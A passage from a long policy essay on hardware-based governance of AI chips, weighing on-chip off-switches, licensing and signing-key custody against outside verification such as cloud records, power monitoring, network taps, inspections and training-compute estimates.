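Security researcher Rohlf (2024) objects that circuits for enforcing rules take up space on the chip that could hold more processing cores. For the off-switches, that space is reasonably small, at 0.5% of the chip's area by Petrie's figure. If the chip lost 0.5% of its speed as a result, owners would barely notice. Petrie would also put the off-switches where signals have time to spare, so that they wouldn't slow the clock.

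There is no comparable answer for FlexHEG yet. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners might tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. Those are rough targets for a design that nobody has tested at full scale. Ansari points out that the cost of passing all of a chip's traffic through another processor is still unknown.

Accidental shutdowns look harder to deal with, because an honest owner needs almost all of a chip's off-switches to work, while a thief has to defeat most of them. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious defect, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one defective block. Petrie replies that chips already contain many components that could stop them working, and that manufacturers know how to test for such defects.

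To handle lost connections, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, backup copies of the signing keys, and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage. But when the power goes off, the blocks' allowances reset to zero, and the blocks then generate new nonces. After a power cut, a data centre couldn't restart its chips until the authoriser replied, even if the old licences hadn't run out. The firmware version works better here because an owner can store several licences in advance.

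A false alarm from a FlexHEG enclosure might destroy the chip. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still lose about three a day. O'Gara and colleagues recognise that even rare false alarms could cause problems at this scale. For agreements that allow inspections, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering without destroying the chip would be safer.

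Rohlf also argues that the controls protect nothing unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will use one that doesn't. CNAS answers that a few allied countries make the most advanced chips, so only they would have to agree to the controls. This argument applies to new chips from those countries, but not to the H100s already in use or to chips that China makes for itself.

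The designs differ most in how well they would handle a change in the rules. Ansari cites a finding that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a computing threshold that seems high today may soon be ordinary. A regulator can change its licensing policy at any time, but a chip with hardwired public keys will keep accepting the same signers for as long as it works. FlexHEG lets the parties replace both the rules and the people who approve them.

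That flexibility creates a different worry for buyers, who can't know what future rules will allow. Petrie and Aarne suggest a permanent minimum, such as the right to run a chip at reduced speed whatever the authorities decide later. A generous minimum would make the rules much less effective, while a very low one would give buyers little protection. If someone found a security flaw in the permanent part, engineers couldn't fix it without the chip owners' cooperation.

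## The case against mandated controls in chips

In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), chief security officer David Reber sets out the company's position that nobody should have even limited remote control over a chip after selling it. NVIDIA's GPUs run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres, and a function that lets a government disable them could let a hacker do the same. Security engineers normally protect a system with several layers so that one mistake can't bring it down, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Reber also points out that governments and companies rushed to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, and he thinks it perverse to start requiring new flaws.

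The main historical example in the statement is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls, but two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key so that investigators could listen in. Researchers found flaws, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it. The example only partly supports NVIDIA's argument, because the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories revealed in 1994, let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The flaw is better evidence that owners will defeat a mandated control than that hackers will take it over.

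A Greek case supports Reber more directly. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They used wiretapping functions that Ericsson had built into its telephone switches for the police. Vodafone hadn't bought the software for managing those functions, so it had no log that would have revealed the intrusion. Proponents of enforcement features want designers to build them now and governments to decide later whether to use them. The Greek case suggests that leaving a control unused can make it more dangerous, because nobody is watching for misuse.

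The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, worries more about haste. In March it opposed the Chip Security Act, warning that a rush to require complex, costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA 2026). In July 2025 SIA, TechNet and other trade associations had asked Congress to let industry and NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate the options before requiring any of them. The worry is reasonable for hardware, because a major design change takes two or three years and owners then use the chips for several more. A poorly designed requirement from 2027 could still cause problems in the 2030s.

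Some critics accept the technology but oppose mandating it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* grants that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government requirement would create the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology.

### A hidden route, a report and an off-switch

People on both sides often fail to distinguish between three functions that carry different risks. A hidden access route lets someone into a chip without the owner's knowledge. A disclosed reporting function sends a known kind of message, such as a signed reply to a location check. A remote off-switch lets an outsider stop or slow the chip, either by sending a command or by declining to renew a licence.

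All of the objections apply to a hidden access route, but none of the main proposals includes one. Transformer points out that location checks based on signal delay don't need a backdoor. It also says NVIDIA sees backdoors and tracking as the same problem, because both could make overseas customers distrust its products. That concern is reasonable, because customers can't easily confirm that a disclosed function is the only one while the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could still read unexplained register fields on a protected H100. These fields probably have an innocent purpose, but a foreign security agency wouldn't assume so.

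The draft law offers some reassurance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says the draft prohibited any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft also made the Commerce Secretary responsible for ensuring that required mechanisms don't introduce exploitable flaws. That duty wouldn't guarantee secure code, but it would give a company grounds to resist a badly designed mechanism. CSIS also says the draft excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data outside data centres. That would exempt many of the machines Reber lists, such as game consoles and self-driving cars.

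An attacker could do less harm with a reporting function than with an off-switch. Someone who took over the location servers couldn't stop a chip, because the chip only signs a number and sends it back. But they could learn the internet addresses and rough positions of many AI data centres, and they could record false times to make honest owners look like smugglers. A careless design might also let them trick the chip into signing something other than a location reply. Engineers can prevent that by allowing the key to sign only messages in one fixed format. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already send out a lot of data about temperature and power use, and that adding location would require little technical change. This is fair for owners who have turned on such monitoring, but others would be opening a new connection.

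NVIDIA's objections are strongest against the off-switch. Its customers already depend on one company's signing key, since the chips run only NVIDIA's firmware. But someone who stole that key would still have to get a malicious update onto each machine, and owners can decline updates. An offline licence removes this protection because the chip stops when no renewal arrives. An attacker could stop chips without the key by keeping the licence service offline. If a million chips used weekly licences, with renewals spread evenly and no spares, about 143,000 chips would stop on each day of an outage. The spare licences and backup keys that designers propose would get honest owners through a short outage, but not a long one.

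Signing keys are sometimes stolen. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and demanded that the company remove its limits on cryptocurrency mining. The group leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to pass off malware as NVIDIA software on Windows. There is no public sign that the hackers got the keys for GPU firmware, but the episode shows that limiting what chips may do can attract attackers.

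The Chip Security Act, as its supporters quote it, doesn't require an off-switch, but opponents can reasonably ask how long that would last. Representative Bill Foster, one of its backers, originally planned a bill that would track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now plans stricter legislation for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, which someone would have to verify before the chip could connect. A buyer who accepts location checks in 2027 might reasonably expect Congress to debate operating licences soon afterwards.

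The fear of freezing poor designs applies mainly to silicon, since a company can fix bad location software with an update. Supporters also say that the bill doesn't prescribe a technology, and that the checks have been tested more than the industry claims. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, cites a location prototype for the H100 that a small team of general software engineers built in a few weeks. The trade associations want proof on a global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A prototype is weak evidence that the checks would work on a million chips in hundreds of networks, but a staged rollout could provide better evidence before a global one.

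### China's summons and what Chinese companies bought

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Reber's statement followed within a week, and MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes it as repeating an earlier denial. The summons is the best evidence that a mandate could reduce sales, because it came when Congress had only proposed one. NVIDIA had sold the H20 without a tracking function, and the regulator published no proof of a backdoor.

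China's later decisions seem inconsistent with a real fear of American hardware. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. Under that month's US rules, it also has to go through the United States for laboratory testing before it reaches China, which should worry a regulator who suspects tampering. Reuters described the decision as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against the growth of its own industry. The same motive would also explain why Beijing later held back large-scale imports.

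Chinese companies have also gone to some trouble to use NVIDIA chips outside official channels. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA servers for Chinese customers such as Alibaba, according to Grunewald. These customers apparently cared more about performance than about possible backdoors, although they may have had misgivings but no good alternative.

A government that wants to favour domestic chips can use a US tracking law to justify this whether or not it believes in the danger, and NVIDIA loses the sale either way. But the cost of the mandate is only the sales that Beijing would otherwise have allowed, and China's treatment of the H20 doesn't show how many those are. It shows even less about buyers in India, Europe or the Gulf, whose governments have smaller chip industries to protect.

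### NVIDIA's own monitoring software

Reber's statement did not rule out voluntary tracking, since it distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding app. Four months later NVIDIA announced its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service. The service is free and its software is open source, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service assesses location from server data and communication delays, which is close to what the Chip Security Act's sponsors want.

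NVIDIA has since made the service less voluntary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. These customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

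The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening. He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The requirement still leaves a lot to NVIDIA's discretion. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that the company hasn't given a start date or said whether the rule covers equipment already installed. It adds that the tool is neither a built-in GPS nor a remote shutdown system, a distinction NVIDIA needs its customers to accept. Because the requirement is a condition of sale, NVIDIA chooses which customers it applies to and decides what happens if one switches the software off. Under the Chip Security Act, by contrast, a company would have to report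 a failed check. CSET's warning that a seller has little reason to look hard for its own missing products also applies here.

One reseller's comments suggest that buyers may object less to the software than to the export rules. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He was more worried about the new US export rules, which he said could end up "vilifying an entire region". But Rudometkin sells the servers, and his customers would have to run the software.

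Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA had privately called tracking feasible, and the company's change of course makes this claim easier to believe. NVIDIA did not confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). MIT Technology Review thought the private admission went further than anything NVIDIA had said publicly, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Either remark would show only that NVIDIA can write the code. The company wouldn't tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling.

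### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever signs a chip's firmware and licences can change the rule the chip enforces. The chip checks only whether a new instruction has a valid signature, so it would enforce either a sensible export control or an act of economic blackmail. Buyers therefore have to ask who controls the signing key as well as what the current rule is.

| Key holder | Replacing a stolen key | If the holder fails or refuses | Who learns where the chips are |
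|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Fast, as it already runs updates and revocation | All the chips it sold lose renewals | A company that also supplies the owner's competitors |
| One government | Needs the chip maker's help | Foreign buyers depend on its politics | That government, perhaps including its spies |
| Third party | Needs the chip maker's help | Another could step in, if the chips accept more than one signer | The third party and anyone who can compel it |
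| Several governments | Slow, but a thief needs several keys | Renewals continue until too many refuse | All of them, unless they see only a pass or fail |

Leaving the licences to NVIDIA, which already holds the firmware key, would be simplest, but a company is subject to the law where it operates. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case when someone else unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel Apple to sign. The operator of a Malaysian data centre with NVIDIA's licences would have to consider what the US government could make NVIDIA sign.

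If the US government held the key itself, buyers would be more directly exposed to shifts in US policy. Washington changed its policy on chip sales to China repeatedly in 2025, but each reversal affected chips that NVIDIA had not yet delivered. If chips needed a licence to operate, another reversal could shut down chips that a customer had already paid for and installed.

A third party may be less neutral than it sounds. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, serves the whole world, but it cut off Iranian banks in 2012 because European law required it to. Third parties can also fail suddenly. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created false ones that someone used to spy on Iranians' Google accounts. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and Dutch government websites had to replace their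 certificates in a hurry. If chips had needed DigiNotar's signature to keep running, withdrawing trust from the company would have stopped them.

Joint signing makes it harder for any one party to abuse the key. If a rule needs signatures from *k* of *n* governments, any *k* of them can impose a rule and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. In the four-of-five arrangement suggested for FlexHEG, four governments would have to collude to impose an abusive rule, but any two could block a sensible one. Requiring all five signatures would let each government veto any rule.

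Joint signing can also withstand accidents better than a single signer can. If each government's signing office were out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others, a single signer would be unavailable for nearly four days a year, a four-of-five group for about nine hours, and a five-of-five group for about 18 days. In a diplomatic crisis, however, allies may withdraw together. If licence renewals also needed four signatures, two governments could shut down every chip in the system by not signing. Requiring fewer signatures for renewals than for new rules would be safer, because a disagreement would leave the old rule in force. But if two signatures were enough, a pair of allies could keep renewing licences for a company that the other three governments had caught cheating.

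Requiring multiple signatures doesn't help if one company still signs the firmware that counts them. NVIDIA could release a version that accepted a single government's signature, or none. Joint control therefore has to extend to the firmware, or to a separate processor whose design all the parties can inspect. Splitting a key within one country doesn't solve the political problem either. The two agencies that held Clipper's keys both belonged to the US government, so the split did little to reassure foreigners.

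### Privacy and compelled reports

A chip's location can be a commercial or military secret, even though it usually isn't personal information. A register of every exported AI chip would show how much computing power each company has and where, and regular checks would show when a new cluster started up. Single-use keys, which protect Pixel owners' privacy, wouldn't help, because a register has to recognise the same chip again. A third party could keep the details and tell governments only about failed checks. That would limit routine snooping, but a court could still order the third party to hand over the whole list, or a hacker could steal it.

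In the United States, a duty to report exported chips would build on existing law. Exporters already have to keep records for five years and hand them over to officials on request. But the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, also limits such demands. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to seek a neutral review first. The court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, and the government might argue that advanced chips belong among them. A foreign owner would probably get little help from *Patel*, because the court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a foreigner's property abroad.

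Foreign law could be a bigger obstacle. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations there from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese company that legally bought H200 chips might break Chinese law if it answered an American location check, and violate its US licence terms if it refused. This conflict would give Beijing a legal reason to reject the chips, in addition to any commercial one.

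### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Independent attackers need to test whether such controls are secure. NVIDIA or the Commerce Department could give outside laboratories, including some in buyers' countries, the source code of a location check and a licensing scheme, and publish the flaws the laboratories find. If the laboratories could use the location check to reach a customer's data, Reber's objection would apply to reporting functions as well as off-switches. If their attacks repeatedly failed, the industry would have to rely on its arguments about trust and cost.

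NVIDIA's new requirement that some neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence could supply the missing evidence on trust. If location checks drive buyers away, those neoclouds should order fewer NVIDIA chips than similar companies that don't have to use it. The comparison would be cleaner in Europe or Japan than in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came under new US licence rules in the same month as the requirement. Even a clear result would only show how buyers respond to a company's condition of sale, and critics such as DQIndia expect a government mandate to do more damage.

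Engineers could test an off-switch on a volunteer fleet whose chips request and check licences as if these were real, but only record when they would have stopped. To be 95% confident that wrongful stoppages affect fewer than one renewal in a million, a tester needs about three million renewals without an error. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs with weekly licences would reach that number in 30 weeks. The test would provide much weaker evidence about the risk of a single fault stopping every chip at once, so the operators would also have to take the licence service down deliberately and see how many chips would still have been running a month later.

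## The case for checking from outside the chip

A rule often doesn't have to act through the chip, although arguments over off-switches and signing keys assume that it does. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, a meter shows how much electricity they draw, and an inspector can count them. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two ways to use hardware for verification, by controlling where chips go and by changing their design. People who favour outside checks want as few changes to the design as possible.

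In a 2024 essay on hardware-enabled mechanisms and their limits, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim asked his colleagues to state what a mechanism adds over software alone and to be wary of committing to one early. Many proposals look weaker when compared with software alone. If a regulator trusts a cloud company to report how many hours a customer used its chips, the company's billing software can already do that. A counter in the chip helps only if the company might lie. Early commitment is risky because chips stay in use for years and may outlast the rule they were built to enforce.

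### Cloud companies' records

Cloud companies already collect much of what a regulator would want, for billing and to catch fraud. Ansari lists the number and type of chips a customer uses, the hours, the connections between chips, the power draw and the network traffic. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. A company could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches, say, half a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

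Checking from outside the chip takes only the company's cooperation or a legal duty. A 2023 US executive order created such a duty by making cloud companies report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, and check the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The records miss anyone who owns their chips. They also miss customers who split a job among several companies, since no company sees the others' records. The 95% figure comes from customers who weren't trying to disguise their work.

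### Measuring electricity

Training a large model draws a lot of power for a long time. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. An ordinary meter would record that power use but couldn't tell training from a climate simulation. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

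Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip's supply current can reveal undeclared work. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply cable of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. The imagined operator had declared three activities: reading prompts, writing text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of only those three and had it flag any five-second stretch that looked different. The method needed no recordings of AI training, so it didn't depend on guessing how a cheat would disguise a training run.

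The model flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or lowering the chip's power limit. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between declared tasks, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Those results are impressive, but the test used only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson also didn't test a diluted form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to a model. That disguise had worked best against earlier detectors, cutting one detector's success rate to 43%. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which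 could be an honest mistake, so someone would have to investigate the alarms or find a way to filter them.

The method also requires more access than putting a clamp on a cable. Someone has to record the declared work on the operator's own chips, which the operator controls. When Kimpson added training to about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every stretch of one hidden training run and raised no alarms during honest work. The verifier therefore has to watch the recordings being made, repeat them over several days, and occasionally test the monitor with training that resembles the declared work.

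Power readings can also help answer a broader question: do the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were busy? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that Heim co-wrote, propose comparing the hours on the meter with the hours the jobs should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

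Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations. An H100 can do at most about 3.56 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation:

10^25 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 7.0 million chip-hours

That accounts for nearly all the time. But if the operator's engineers actually reached 50% utilisation, the run took only 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.4 million were available for hidden work, enough to run 1,950 H100s for the same month. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high utilisation to close this gap, but then honest operators with less efficient software would have hours they couldn't explain.

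### Recording network traffic

A device called a network tap can copy some of the data that chips exchange during training. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry around a terabyte per second, and adding taps would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Taps between servers are easier to fit because the equipment is more standard and the traffic is closer to 100 GB/s. Even at that rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample.

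Nobody yet knows how to use a sample of tapped traffic to show that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else. Taps are also useless on encrypted links, such as those between Blackwell GPUs, unless the operator shares the keys.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the device at the edge of the data centre instead. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Innocent substitutes won't do, because their hashes would differ. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would catch it with this probability, however much traffic there was:

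1 − (1 − 0.001)^3200 ≈ 96%

Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, lets the operator read everything that goes to the verifier. The device also rewrites the timing and address details of each packet, where the operator could otherwise hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

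The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site, but it can't detect the work itself. An operator could train a forbidden model and keep it on site. Someone could also carry the model out on a drive or run a cable past the device, so the scheme depends on guards or cameras around the building.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The operator hands over the code, the training data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one on trusted machines, and checks whether the result matches the later one. For a chatbot, the verifier would rerun a random selection of prompts.

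The results may not match exactly, because AI chips introduce small random differences. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments these differences look small compared with the signs of cheating, and that operators could remove them with little overhead when a model is only answering prompts.

Rerunning a declared job can expose a false description of it. Someone determined to cheat might still submit code that appears to train a model but copies in numbers prepared beforehand, or join pieces of different runs. Requiring random starting values and a random data order makes this harder, as does checking that each checkpoint fits its most recent training data best. But a random data order can't be fixed in advance for a model that generates its own training data as it learns, and researchers have done little testing of these defences.

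Rerunning an operator's declared jobs requires more sensitive material than any other outside method. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a jointly guarded cluster, where the verifier supplies and secures the machines and the operator controls what information leaves the cluster. Even a perfect rerun gives the verifier no information about jobs the operator never declared.

### Sending inspectors

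Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register, check the seals on sensors, and look for hidden rooms, extra power cables or unmetered generators. Nuclear inspectors visit some facilities during construction to compare the building with its plans, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Cameras designed to reveal tampering could watch the chips between visits.

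An inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so inspections are mainly useful as a check on the other methods. They require repeated entry to the site, usually with an escort from the operator. Inspections are also an option under the Chip Security Act, where they would be used for the simpler task of confirming that chips haven't moved.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods in the fullest scheme so far. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for months. A verifier has to establish four things: that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared sites did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared sites. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which might eventually establish all four:

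| Layer | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed records from the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines |
| Physical sensors | Power use, combined with rerunning declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who choose to report |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to inspectors |
| National intelligence | Spying, including intercepted communications |

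Only the first layer depends on features inside the AI chip. Satellite images and inspections to find hidden sites are supplements, because someone cheating could evade them.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini credits 1,254, and every contributor is a potential witness. But a government could limit a violation to a small, closely watched group, and there will be fewer potential witnesses as AI does more of the engineering. For the technical layers, Baker and colleagues outline a plausible countermeasure to every evasion they thought of, but they expect that violators will be able to evade those layers until researchers make substantial progress.

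Using several layers of checks helps only if they don't all miss the same violation. A cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If a scheme catches 99% of hidden jobs at declared sites but only 20% of undeclared sites, a cheat will build an undeclared site and have an 80% chance of avoiding detection.

### Chips at undeclared sites

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement will fail first at undeclared sites. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

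Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. The main clue is cooling equipment that is far too large for an ordinary building of that size. But Epoch AI's search for large sites, which used satellite images, permits and company documents, located only 15% of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips. The search left out smaller sites, so a government that also looked for those could find more.

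Sales records cover more chips, connecting 15.7 million to an owner, though not necessarily to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

Whether such sites matter depends on how much computation a violation takes. Different proposals would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The table shows how long H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% utilisation.

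| Hidden site | Visible cooling | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s, 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100s, 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

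Breaking a limit of 10^27 operations quickly takes a site large enough for satellites to find, but a site with as much cooling equipment as a hospital could break a limit of 10^24 in a month. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a limit meant to prevent that ability has to fall too.

As the limit falls, data centres get harder to find, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Monitoring known chips also gets more expensive, but each chip is no harder to monitor than before. Tracking new chips from the factory remains feasible too, because very few companies can make them.

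The 10-megawatt figure is rough. It comes from one study, whose software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. The largest of the four used 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be well under 10 megawatts. The figure also assumes that owners aren't hiding their sites. An owner who generated power on site and disguised the cooling might conceal a much larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

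### The reply from supporters of on-chip methods

Supporters of on-chip methods object that outside checks work only while the operator lets the verifier in. A government that expelled the inspectors and removed the sensors would keep a working data centre, whereas chips that needed licences would eventually stop working. This is their best argument, but an expulsion would at least be a warning. Under nuclear agreements, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

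They also doubt that outside checks can be scaled up enough. Baker and colleagues accept that precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

The other worry is trade secrets, which FlexHEG's designers had already raised about inspectors. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, gives the example of a developer using hardware to prove that its model passed certain safety tests. The worry applies mostly to rerunning, since hashes and current readings reveal much less. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting owners' secrets among the challenges that on-chip methods still have to meet, so those methods don't remove the problem either.

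On-chip and external checks can compensate for each other's weaknesses. If a chip signed records of its own work, a probe measuring its electrical current could show whether it had been busy at times the records left out. The guarantee processor proposed for new chips already combines the two approaches, and Baker and colleagues class it as a kind of network tap.

The combination would help most with undeclared sites. If officials tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. New chips that needed a licence would also be of little use in a secret data centre. Neither measure would affect the H100s already missing, so officials would still have to look for those using satellites, sales records and informants until the chips wore out.

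## Can a chip show an auditor what it was used for?

An official who has found an AI chip still has to learn how its owner used it, because some legal duties depend on that use. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The EU relies on developers to report the number of operations, and Ansari notes that no government has set up an independent technical way to check it.

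The circuits in the chips used for training only multiply numbers, read memory and exchange messages. Nothing in the silicon marks where a training run begins or which model the work was for.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

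C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilisation as a share of that peak. Suppose a company trains a model on 8,000 H100s for 40 days, or 7.68 million chip-hours. Each chip can do 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, and the company puts utilisation at 35%:

8,000 × 3,456,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The run is 4% below the threshold. An auditor could check the first three numbers against invoices and a datasheet, but not the utilisation, and any error in it changes the total by the same proportion. If the true utilisation was 40%, the run took 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP and the extra duties apply. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can be anything from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could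 report 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.24 × 10^25.

The other method starts from the model. For many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens therefore takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate.

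A 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre recommended that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them could expose a mistake or a false report. The comparison would catch careless developers more reliably than dishonest ones, who could adjust the utilisation figure until the two estimates agreed.

Chip-hours alone can clear most customers. Even at full speed, an H100 would need 2.8 million hours to do 10^25 16-bit operations, or 1.4 million hours with 8-bit numbers, which it handles twice as fast. A customer who rented fewer hours can't have reached the threshold on those chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, suggests using this kind of upper limit on computation to decide which customers a regulator needs to look at.

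### Arithmetic that the law leaves out

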